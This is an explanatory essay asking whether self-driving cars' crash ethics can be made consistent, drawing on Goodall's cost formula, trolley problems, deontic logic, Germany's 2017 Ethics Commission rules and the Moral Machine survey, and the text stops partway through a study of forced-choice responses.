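# Can the moral judgments of self-driving cars be made consistent when people's values differ?

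## What would it mean for a car's moral judgments to be consistent?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone. By Waymo's count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, though the human benchmark leaves out freeways. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars strayed into construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

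Self-driving software has to weigh one person's risk against another's, and people disagree about how it should do so. Whether these judgments can be made consistent depends on which of at least five meanings of "consistent" we use.

### Where the value judgments are

Some crashes are unavoidable. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives the example of a car boxed in at a traffic signal while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car couldn't avoid the collision and could at most reduce its severity.

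Sometimes, though, the program can select among crashes. Goodall's main case puts the car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. Veering off the bridge guarantees a severe crash for one vehicle. Hitting the bus head-on means a moderate crash for two. Squeezing past on the right will probably end in a severe crash for two vehicles, with a small chance of no crash at all. To pick one of these, the program needs something like the following formula, which Goodall offers as a primitive version:

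$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of one path the car could take, $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ on that path, and $s(x)$ is how bad that outcome would be. The program multiplies badness by probability, adds up the results for each path, and chooses the path with the lowest total. Engineers can estimate the probabilities from physics and crash data, but they can't measure $s$. Somebody has to decide how bad a death, a broken leg and a wrecked car are on a single scale.

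Timing makes this more uncomfortable. People tend to excuse a human driver's bad swerve as panic because the driver had only a fraction of a second to react. But the programmer settled the car's logic months or years earlier, with time to think.

Ordinary driving requires the same sort of judgment, even when nobody crashes. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, wrote in The Conversation that he was surprised when lab meetings were spent on how a self-driving car should approach a crosswalk, a question he had thought easy. Above walking pace, the car can't stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but driving at walking pace would make trips impractically slow. Choosing a speed therefore means deciding how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable to save passengers time.

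A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts some of the danger from the cyclist to the car's passengers. Human drivers make these trade-offs all day without thinking of them as ethical choices, and they don't always make them fairly. Himmelreich cites researchers in Portland who found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. He writes that "algorithms become policy," since a software setting affects every car that runs it, while a driver's habits affect only one.

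### The trolley problem and the three-way case

The trolley problem, which writers usually trace to Philippa Foot in 1967, is philosophers' stock example of a choice about who gets hurt. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an observer can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In a later variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Either action results in one death instead of five, yet most philosophers accept diverting the trolley and most laypeople balk at pushing the man, according to *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018).

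Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, so if deaths are all that count, pulling the lever and pushing someone are either both right or both wrong. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong, or some duties binding, even when breaking the rule would lead to a better outcome, so a deontologist can pull the lever but refuse to push.

Driving rarely resembles the trolley problem, so here is a case designed for cars, with invented figures. A car with one passenger is driving lawfully through a green light when an adult looking at a phone steps out against the signal, too close for the car to stop. A bystander is on the pavement to one side, and a barrier is on the other. The car's program has four options, each of which endangers only one person.

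| Option | Who is in danger | Chance that this person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | The careless crosser | 40% |
| Swerve onto the pavement | The bystander | 20% |
| Swerve into the barrier | The passenger | 30% |
| Drive on without braking | The careless crosser | 90% |

We call this the three-way case because only three of the options are serious. Driving on is not one of them, since it endangers the same person as braking does, at more than twice the risk, and makes nobody safer. We keep it in the table as a check, because a set of rules that can't exclude it is missing something basic.

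A consequentialist who counts every death equally swerves onto the pavement, because 0.2 expected deaths is fewer than 0.3 or 0.4. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to steer a danger onto someone it wasn't threatening brakes in lane. Goodall's formula can't settle their disagreement, because it takes the disputed values as inputs. If $s$ is 1 for every death, swerving onto the pavement comes out best. But someone might count the crosser's death at less than half of anyone else's, because the crosser created the danger. With the same crash physics, braking then comes out best, since 0.4 times anything under 0.5 is less than 0.2.

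### Five things "consistent" can mean

1. *The rules don't contradict one another.* Logically consistent rules never demand incompatible actions in the same situation. "Never swerve onto the pavement" and "always take the option with the lowest chance of death" fail this test in the three-way case, because the lowest chance of death is on the pavement.
2. *The rules leave no gaps.* Complete rules give a verdict in every situation the car can meet. "Never swerve onto the pavement" is incomplete on its own, since it doesn't settle whether to brake or hit the barrier.
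3. *The ranking has no cycles.* In a coherent ranking, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who puts braking above the pavement, the pavement above the barrier and the barrier above braking has gone in a circle.
4. *The same person gives the same answer on different days.* Someone who would brake on Monday and hit the barrier on Friday, with nothing in the case changed, does not.
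5. *Different people agree.* One person wants the car to brake because the crosser caused the trouble, and another wants it to hit the barrier because the passenger chose to ride in it.

A set of rules can have one of these properties and lack another. Freedom from contradiction is cheap, for instance. A lone rule against swerving onto the pavement can't clash with anything, and an empty rulebook is the safest of all, because it never gives a verdict. The trouble starts when someone tries to fill the gaps. "Always take the option with the lowest chance of death" gives a verdict nearly everywhere, ties aside. Add it to the pavement rule and the three-way case goes from having too few answers to having two that clash. (Goodall thinks that any list of rules will leave gaps, however long it gets.)

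Cycles are harder to spot, because each step can have a decent reason. Suppose a woman compares the options two at a time. Between the crosser and the bystander, she decides by fault, so she prefers braking to the pavement. The bystander and the passenger are both blameless, so she decides by risk and prefers the pavement at 20% to the barrier at 30%. Between the passenger and the crosser, she reasons that anyone who rides in a dangerous machine has accepted some of its danger, which cancels out the crosser's fault. She therefore decides by risk again and prefers the barrier at 30% to braking at 40%. She gives exactly one answer for each pair, but none of the three options is best, because for each one there is another she prefers.

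Consistency over time is a problem for people more than for software. A fixed program will normally return the same output whenever it gets the same input, but the people whose judgments went into it may change their answers. Roff warns that intuitions make unreliable data and points to two classic results about choice under uncertainty. In the Allais paradox, people's choice between two gambles shifts when the experimenter changes a part that both gambles share. In the Ellsberg paradox, people prefer known odds to unknown ones in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. These results make it risky to assume that people's answers will be consistent with one another. However, both concern bets rather than crashes, and neither depends on asking the same question twice, so they don't show that anyone's view of the three-way case changes from week to week.

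Agreement is also separate. Two people can each have a complete, coherent and steady ranking of the three options and still want different things from the car. The Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom a car should spare, suggests that such disagreement is common. People can also agree on too little to settle the choice. Presumably nobody wants the car to drive on without braking, but ruling that out still leaves three options. People can even agree on a contradiction. Many would accept both the pavement rule and the lowest-chance rule until they met a case where the two conflict.

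A judgment can be consistent in all five senses and still be wrong. The rule "always drive on without braking" is monstrous, but it contradicts nothing, has no gaps, produces no cycles and gives the same result every day. If everyone accepted it, it would be consistent in every sense.

### Do such dilemmas matter?

Some people who know these cars well think the whole subject is misguided. David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He says that, in theory, a self-driving car could never face an accident it can't prevent.

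The claim is false when put that strongly. Goodall's boxed-in car can't escape the truck, and Himmelreich's point about the child at the crosswalk holds for any car above walking pace. The record so far also contradicts the claim. A Waymo car struck a child in January 2026 (Defant, 2026, *Driverless Cars and Human Error*), and Waymo's own data list seven injury crashes involving pedestrians through June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 93.

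A weaker version of Twohig's claim, that a careful car will almost never have to choose *between* victims, looks much more plausible. Nothing in those figures suggests that any of the seven crashes involved such a choice. Even if all of them had, that would be one such choice per 39 million miles.

Himmelreich complains that "Extreme situations are a distraction," because an answer to the cliff-edge case doesn't help an engineer decide how fast to approach a crosswalk, where it's uncertain who will be affected and how badly. His complaint doesn't depend on dilemmas being impossible. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) similarly argues for planning for a world in which no car, autonomous or not, kills anyone. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) attributes to a Stanford researcher the view that the existing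 social contract around driving essentially solves the problem already. In the three-way case, that would presumably mean braking in lane and staying off the pavement. It's less clear how much the contract would require a car to slow down for a distracted adult who is still on the curb, when a range of speeds is lawful.

Roff makes the most technical objection. She expects self-driving cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process. Because the state of the road is never certain, the program assigns probabilities to the possible states, picks the action with the best expected reward over the steps to come, updates the probabilities after observing what happens, and picks again. The car therefore makes a long series of choices under uncertainty, whereas the person at the trolley lever makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow. Roff also argues that "unless one already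 knows the right answer, the math cannot help," because a system that learns by trial would need to go through hundreds or thousands of simulated dilemmas with the right answer already marked, and philosophers haven't agreed on the right answer.

That last point is correct, and it's a good reason not to expect a learning algorithm to discover ethics. The objection that trolley cases don't match real driving succeeds only in part. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a lack of realism isn't enough to discredit a thought experiment; the critic has to name a difference that blocks the inference from the imagined case to the road. Roff names two, certainty and timing. The three-way case addresses certainty, since its outcomes are probabilities, but not timing. A real car might well have slowed before the crosser left the curb, and it would keep revising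 its estimates during the swerve. The case is therefore a poor model of how a car drives, though it can still reveal the ranking that guides the car's choices.

A car needs some ranking whether or not it faces a crash. If every figure in the three-way case is divided by ten thousand, the risks resemble those on an ordinary street. One setting of speed and lane position carries a 4 in 100,000 chance of killing the crosser, another a 2 in 100,000 chance of killing the bystander, and a third a 3 in 100,000 chance of killing the passenger. Someone bears the risk whichever setting the engineers choose. The critics don't really deny this. Roff wants people to question the engineers who choose a car's objectives, and Himmelreich wants a whole city or society to settle the balance between safety and mobility. Both are arguments about how much each person's risk should count.

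Shrinking the numbers can change some people's verdicts, though. A consequentialist who counts expected deaths ranks the options the same way at any scale. But a deontologist who would never steer a 20% chance of death onto a bystander might not object to a chance of 2 in 100,000, which is closer to the risk people accept whenever they walk beside a road. So nobody can simply copy a verdict from the dramatic case into the settings for a quiet street, and to that extent Himmelreich is right.

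## Why do short lists of crash rules run out or contradict one another?

Written rules might make a car's judgments consistent, because computers follow instructions exactly. Goodall tries this with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, replacing "robot" with "automated vehicle". Under the First Law, the car may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

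Asimov wrote his laws of robotics to show how such a system fails, and they fail for cars too. Hard braking can give passengers whiplash, so a car that applied the First Law literally could never brake suddenly, even to avoid a collision. It might never leave the driveway, since entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone.

The First Law does cover the driveway example, so the example isn't really a gap. The law requires the car to stay put, which is useless and may also violate the First Law itself. If the passenger is having a heart attack, a car that stays in the driveway allows a human being to come to harm. Gaps appear when somebody tries to repair the law.

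### Why the list keeps growing

An engineer could add exceptions for whiplash and for the ordinary risks of traffic, but someone would then have to define "ordinary" in a way that covers snow, school runs and ambulances. Goodall calls this work "somewhat futile" because cars keep encountering novel situations, freak accidents and new road designs, and upgrades to the cars raise further questions.

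Somebody also has to settle each addition to the list "with absolute moral authority". In the bridge example, where a bus veers into the car's lane, Goodall asks whether it matters how many passengers the bus has, if any, and whether they are adults or children. He doesn't think ethics has advanced far enough to answer. A programmer who could list every possible crash in advance would still have no authority to say who should come off worst in each. A panel that everyone trusted might have that authority, but it would still fail to think of some crashes.

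Ending a list with the rule "in any other case, brake" closes nearly all its gaps, so it goes too far to argue that every list must have them. Goodall proposes a similar fallback. His first set of rules would contain only widely accepted principles: property damage is better than injury, injury is better than death, and vulnerable road users get protection first. Where those principles don't settle the choice, for example between two paths with similar injuries, the car would use a numerical safety metric. If the rules still don't cover a case, or they conflict, or the right action is uncertain, the car should "brake and evade".

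The three-way case shows how much these rules leave open. Every serious option risks a death, so preferring injury to death doesn't decide between them. Protecting vulnerable road users favors hitting the barrier, since the crosser and the bystander are on foot and the passenger is inside a car. But someone could accept that principle in general and still object to a 30% chance of killing the passenger to protect a person who crossed against the signal. If that makes the right action uncertain, the fallback applies, but it could mean braking, which endangers the crosser, or evading, which takes the car onto the pavement or into the barrier.

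So Goodall's argument works better as a claim about the quality of the verdicts. A short list can cover every case if its last rule is a catch-all, but nobody will have thought through the verdicts that rule gives.

Crash rules have gaps because the people who wrote them didn't foresee a situation or couldn't agree on it. A catch-all rule closes those gaps. This kind of incompleteness is unrelated to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, has mechanically checkable axioms and includes enough arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding an axiom to such a system always leaves new undecidable statements.

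### Three reasonable rules that clash

Suppose a manufacturer adopts three rules: never strike a pedestrian, never leave the carriageway (the part of the road meant for vehicles), and never sacrifice the passenger. Because the program can't be certain of any outcome, we read each rule as a ban on creating a serious risk of what it forbids. We also assume that the barrier stands at the edge of the carriageway, so hitting it doesn't count as leaving.

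| Option | Never strike a pedestrian | Never leave the carriageway | Never sacrifice the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys |
| Swerve onto the pavement | Breaks | Breaks | Obeys |
| Swerve into the barrier | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks |
| Drive on without braking | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys |

No option obeys all three rules. Deleting the carriageway rule doesn't resolve the conflict, because no option obeys both the passenger rule and the pedestrian rule. Deleting the passenger rule leaves the barrier as the only permitted option. Deleting the pedestrian rule lets the car brake, but it also lets the car drive on without braking.

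Those two options have identical rows in the table. A flat ban on striking pedestrians treats a 40% chance of killing the crosser the same as a 90% chance, so counting broken rules can't decide between the options either.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can show where the contradiction comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* derives it from two obligations that nobody can meet together, plus two principles. The first is that "ought" implies "can", which means nobody is obliged to do the impossible. The second, agglomeration, is that if each of two acts is obligatory, doing both is obligatory.

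A car has no duties, so the obligations here belong to the people who program it. Let $A$ stand for keeping every pedestrian out of serious danger, $B$ for keeping the passenger out of serious danger, $O$ for "ought" and $C$ for "can".

1. $OA$ (the pedestrian rule)
2. $OB$ (the passenger rule)
3. $\neg C(A \land B)$ (in the three-way case, the car can't do both)
4. $O(A \land B) \rightarrow C(A \land B)$ ("ought" implies "can")
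5. $(OA \land OB) \rightarrow O(A \land B)$ (agglomeration)
6. $O(A \land B)$ (from lines 1, 2 and 5)
7. $\neg O(A \land B)$ (from lines 3 and 4)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. The car can meet either obligation alone, since hitting the barrier achieves $A$ and braking achieves $B$. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so these seven lines also prove that the car ought to drive on without braking.

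### Ways out of the contradiction

To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up one of the first five lines. We can't give up line 3, which is a fact about the road, so we have to choose from the two principles and the two obligations.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. He argued that someone who sees the conflict thinks he ought to do *each* thing but doesn't think he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both. Without agglomeration, line 6 doesn't follow.

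Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about what a moral conflict is but thinks that rejecting agglomeration gives up too much. He borrows the example of Smith, a pacifist. By law, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Clearly, he ought to perform alternative service, but we can't reach that conclusion without agglomeration, which lets us combine the two obligations.

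Driving involves many inferences like this. A car behind a stalled truck ought to stop or change lanes, and it ought not to stop on a freeway, so it ought to change lanes. Beirlaen avoids the contradiction by joining two obligations only when both can be met, which preserves the inferences about Smith and the truck. But our car's programmers still have both $OA$ and $OB$, with no instruction about which to act on.

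A second derivation doesn't use agglomeration. In the three-way case, keeping the passenger safe unavoidably puts a pedestrian in danger. Suppose that whoever ought to do something also ought to do whatever it makes unavoidable. Then $O\neg A$ follows from $OB$, so the programmers ought to endanger a pedestrian. But the pedestrian rule gives $OA$, and surely the same thing can't be both obligatory and forbidden.

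According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles in this version are harder to give up than "ought implies can" and agglomeration. Philosophers who believe in real dilemmas commonly reject the principle about unavoidable consequences, which has a known weakness. Nobody can help a robbery victim unless someone has been robbed, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to have been robbed.

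Others have given up "ought implies can". That also keeps the logic consistent, but it's the least useful choice for a programmer, because the rules could then require the impossible.

It seems more natural to say that one of the obligations lapses. W. D. Ross, another British philosopher, held in 1930 that particular circumstances can override any moral rule. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. He ought normally to return it, but here preventing harm matters more. Drivers treat most road rules this way, and nobody blames a driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child.

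If duties are defeasible in this sense, line 1 or line 2 is false in the three-way case and the contradiction disappears. But Ross didn't think one duty always overrides another, so someone has to judge which obligation lapses in each situation, which is Goodall's problem again. The philosopher Alan Donagan kept moral rules absolute by building unstated conditions into them, but someone would have to write those conditions out for a car, and the list would start growing again.

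Ranking the rules in a fixed order would settle many conflicts, but not those in which a rule conflicts with itself. The standard example is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and if she refuses, both will. Her duty to save her child applies to each of them, so ranking it above her other duties doesn't help her choose. Similarly, if we replace the barrier in the three-way case with a second pavement and a second bystander, every option breaks the rule against striking pedestrians, and moving that rule up or down the list doesn't resolve the conflict.

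People who deny that moral dilemmas exist reply that Sophie's real duty is to save one child *or* the other. We already think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. The reply works well when the two people are in the same position, but it's less helpful when one faces a 40% risk and caused the danger, while the other faces a 20% risk and didn't.

Finally, we can accept that some dilemmas are real, and that in these cases the car's makers fail in a duty to someone whatever it does. The usual argument is that a decent person in a true conflict would feel guilty whichever way they acted, and since guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, they must do wrong either way.

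An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that guilt is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Bill is driving lawfully when a seven-year-old on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill couldn't have seen the boy coming and did nothing wrong, yet he feels something very like guilt, and we'd find it odd if he didn't. We can therefore explain why Bill might visit the boy's parents without accepting that real dilemmas exist. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise should still make it up to the other person. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could owe an explanation or compensation to someone injured while crossing the road even if the car steered the right way, though none of this helps programmers decide which way that is.

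### Consistent in some other world

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus believed that moral dilemmas are real but denied that they make a moral code inconsistent. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), she called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every situation that arises there. Our three rules are consistent by this definition, because in a world where nobody steps out in front of cars and no bus drifts out of its lane, a car can keep to the carriageway and endanger no one.

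The test does exclude some rules. Williams mentions a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. He couldn't do both, whatever the facts were. The three crash rules aren't absurd in that way, because they conflict only when a person with a phone is in the road.

Marcus's definition is looser than the one we have been using, under which a set of rules is inconsistent if any two of them clash in a single situation. The stricter definition matters more to a car's designer. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, accepts Marcus's point about logic but doubts that it comforts anyone facing a dilemma. His example is a defense attorney who must keep a client's secrets and must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. An attorney could easily meet both duties in a world where clients never lied, but that does not help an attorney whose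 client has just lied.

McConnell thinks people look to a moral theory for guidance. A theory can fail to provide it by recommending incompatible actions or none at all, and lists of crash rules fail in the same two ways. An attorney can stop to think or ask a colleague, but a car has to act within a second or so. If its rules conflict, what it does may depend on an arbitrary detail of the code, such as which rule the program checks first.

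McConnell also describes conflicts that arise between people when neither faces a dilemma alone. In one example, two parents have each promised a daughter the same doll, and the only shop that sells it has one left. Either parent could keep the promise, but they can't both. Similarly, suppose two cars with identical software approach a rockfall from opposite directions, and there is one safe gap. Each program selects the gap as the best way to protect its passenger, and if both cars take it, they collide. McConnell shows that even a theory that tells everyone to produce the best foreseeable consequences can lead to such conflicts. Testing a rule list on one car at a time can therefore miss them.

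Still, Marcus's definition suggests that when rules conflict only because of the facts, designers can prevent some conflicts by changing those facts. For example, a car that slows down earlier will less often face a situation where its rules conflict.

### The German Ethics Commission's rules

Germany has an official list of this kind. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a government commission, sets out twenty rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the fourteen-member commission, which included a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the national automobile club. Under Rule 5, designers should use every technical option, from better brakes to smarter road infrastructure, to prevent critical situations. Rules 7, 8 and 9 matter most for the three-way case.

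Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires programs to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. The commission itself found problems with this seemingly safe rule. The property might be a road tanker that could spill oil if hit, or equipment whose loss would cut power to a metropolitan region. The commission admits that no general rule can cover every such case, but it adopted this one because it is feasible and should prevent the most harm in most cases. That is a sensible way to treat a short list, and by taking it the commission concedes much of Goodall's point. Rule 7 doesn't settle the three-way case, because every option endangers a person.

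Rule 8 concerns "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission holds that nobody can clearly standardize these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question, because of how courts treat human drivers. Under German law, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court decides this afterward, considering the special circumstances, and the commission doesn't think programmers can turn such hindsight into instructions written in advance. It may be right, but a car without an instruction for the three-way case will still hit somebody. Rule 8 leaves programmers to decide what the car should do in that case, and explains why any decision will be open to criticism.

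Rule 9 has four parts:

- Programs must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may "offset victims against one another".
- Manufacturers may be justified in using "general programming" to keep the number of injuries down.
- The parties who help generate the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

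The ban on offsetting victims seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. A program that steers toward one person to avoid hitting three reduces injuries, but it seems to do so by offsetting one victim against three.

The commission's defense depends on nobody knowing who the victims will be when the crash program is written. It starts from a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, commission member Christoph Lütge applies this to a hijacked airliner, which contains real people we can identify, whereas a crash program's victims are still unknown. The commission compares the program to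 compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody knows who those few will be.

One difficulty with this defense is that programmers write all crash software in advance, so timing can't separate permitted programs from forbidden ones. An instruction to minimize casualties is general programming when someone writes it. But by the time the car carries it out, the sensors have detected particular people in its path, and the program compares them.

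The other difficulty is the commission's condition for minimizing the number of victims, which could be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose the three-way case is certain to happen once, and that everyone is equally likely to be the crosser, the bystander or the passenger. Braking then gives each person about a 13% chance of death (a third of 40%), the barrier gives 10%, and the pavement gives just under 7%. Before people know which role they will have, everyone's risk is lowest with a program that swerves onto the pavement.

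But someone who never steps out against a signal, and is equally likely to be the bystander or the passenger, is in no danger if the car brakes and has a 10% chance of death if it swerves onto the pavement. A program that minimizes deaths makes this person worse off in this case, though they might still gain from it over all the crashes a car could have. Even then, they would hardly gain as much as people who cross carelessly.

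The two parts of rule 9 are consistent if the rule is read narrowly. On this reading, programmers may reduce injuries by making cars slow down sooner, brake harder and avoid people where there is room, but they may not make cars redirect danger toward someone who wasn't already at risk. This fits the commission's statement that it won't allow the sacrifice of one person to save several, but it permits much less than the rule first appears to.

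The narrow reading doesn't cover cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. Goodall's bus on the bridge is probably one of these, since the people in both vehicles are at risk before the car does anything. The commission thought it would seem reasonable in these cases to require the option that kills the fewest people, but its members couldn't fully agree, and it asked for further study.

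In the three-way case, the last part of rule 9 forbids steering onto the pavement, because the bystander has nothing to do with the traffic. It's harder to say whether the crosser is "involved", because they aren't operating a dangerous machine but did help create the danger by stepping out.

If the crosser counts as involved, then both people at risk are involved, and the only part of rule 9 that applies is its permission to reduce the number of injuries. Each option endangers one person, so counting the people at risk gives a tie. Choosing the barrier results in fewer expected deaths, 0.3 against 0.4. But the commission also says in its commentary that nobody may oblige a car's user to give up their own life for others.

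If the crosser counts as uninvolved, the car must not sacrifice the crosser for the passenger, and the passenger still has no duty to die for the crosser. This is the same clash we found between the pedestrian rule and the passenger rule. It can be avoided only if a car that brakes as hard as it can and still hits someone hasn't "sacrificed" them. On that reading the car should brake, but rule 9 doesn't define "sacrifice", so the programmers have to decide whether to read it that way.

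## How far do people disagree about whom a car should spare?

The German commission left programmers to decide what counts as "sacrificing" someone. One way to settle such questions is to ask the public. The largest attempt so far is the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The decisions show clear majorities on some questions but much less about how far individuals disagree, and later experiments suggest that many people have no fixed answer in hard cases.

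### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. A visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of twenty, which includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

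The scenarios test nine factors. Eight concern whom people would rather spare: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, the young or the old, legal or illegal crossers, people of higher or lower status, the fit or the less fit, women or men, and pedestrians or passengers. The ninth is whether people would rather the car stayed on course or swerved. Each session has 13 scenarios: two for each of the six factors that concern who the characters are or how many there are, and one that is completely random. Swerving, crossing signals and who is inside the car vary at random. This produces about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

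To measure how much each factor mattered, the researchers computed its *average marginal component effect*. For age, let $Y$ be 1 when a respondent spares a group and 0 when the respondent lets it die. The effect is then the difference between two averages:

$$\text{effect of age} = \bar{Y}_{\text{young}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old}}$$

Because the website assigns the other features at random, young groups are as likely as old ones to be in the car's path or crossing on red. Those features cancel out over millions of decisions, which leaves the effect of age. (The full calculation also adds weights, because the website shows some combinations more often than others.)

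The effect of age was 0.49, the difference between how often respondents spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one. Because every age scenario sets one group against the other, the two rates add up to 100%, so respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The weakest of the nine preferences, for staying on course, had an effect of only 0.06, or a 53–47 split.

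The strongest preferences were for sparing the young over the old, humans over pets, and more lives over fewer. Awad and colleagues found that in most countries, 70% to 80% of decisions spared the larger group (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.60), and about 62% to 73% spared people who were crossing legally (0.25 to 0.45). Respondents spared a character labeled a criminal less often than a dog.

These figures cover only part of the three-way case. The effect of crossing legally comes from scenarios in which the car must hit either pedestrians crossing on green or pedestrians crossing on red. That resembles the choice between the careless crosser and the bystander, except that our bystander isn't on the road. The effect of being a pedestrian or a passenger comes only from scenarios without crossing signals, so we can't infer from it how people weigh a *careless* pedestrian against a passenger. Every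 death in the Moral Machine is also certain, whereas the three-way case involves only risks of death.

### Differences between countries

The researchers put the nine effects on a common scale for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar results. This produced three large clusters.

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
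- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. But the clusters hardly differed on whether to spare people who cross legally.

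Individual countries did differ on that question. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because these respondents are used to seeing people break rules without punishment, and argue that it limits how far other countries can adopt the German rule against sacrificing people who aren't involved in creating the risk.

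The link is real but small. In a country one standard deviation higher on the World Bank's rule-of-law index, the preference for sparing people who crossed legally was 3.4 percentage points stronger. This preference is the share of decisions that spared legal crossers minus the share that spared illegal crossers. Because the two shares add up to 100%, changing only about 1.7% of decisions would produce that difference. People in countries with weak institutions still mostly spared legal crossers, but by a narrower margin.

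The sample wasn't representative either. Among respondents who gave demographic details, about 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the census, only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. Reweighting helps, but it assumes that older women who play an online game about car crashes think like those who don't. The researchers tell policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

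### Averages can hide opposite answers

After their session, 492,921 respondents filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These traits had little effect on the nine preferences, as none changed a preference by as much as 0.1 or reversed one. For example, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, but they still favored female characters on average.

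The average effect of age doesn't show how much people agree, because two towns could have the same average and very different levels of disagreement. Suppose everyone in the first town thinks alike and spares the younger group in three dilemmas out of four, siding with the older group only when the younger one is crossing on red. In the second town, three quarters of the residents always spare the younger group and one quarter always spare the older. Both towns spare the younger group 75% of the time and the older group 25% of the time, so the effect of age is 0.5 in each, even though residents of the first town never disagree about age and a quarter of those in the second reject the majority's view every time.

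If this minority contains the same proportion of men, graduates, churchgoers and rich people as the rest of the second town, a survey would find no link between these traits and people's views. So the Moral Machine's result shows that disagreement isn't closely linked to demographic traits, but it doesn't show how much people disagree.

Awad and colleagues call the individual variations they found "not essential information for policymakers." That's fair if the aim is to predict a country's average. But someone who has to get a rule accepted would want to know which of the two towns they live in. In the first town, a rule that considered both age and crossing signals could satisfy everybody. In the second town, any rule about age would overrule somebody, and the dissenters would be hard to find because they look like everyone else.

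### Did the forced choice create the preferences?

Visitors to the Moral Machine cannot answer that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the missing option is why people seem to want cars to treat lives unequally.

The main study used answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, after excluding those who failed attention checks. The samples roughly matched each country's population. About half the participants had to choose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. Their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

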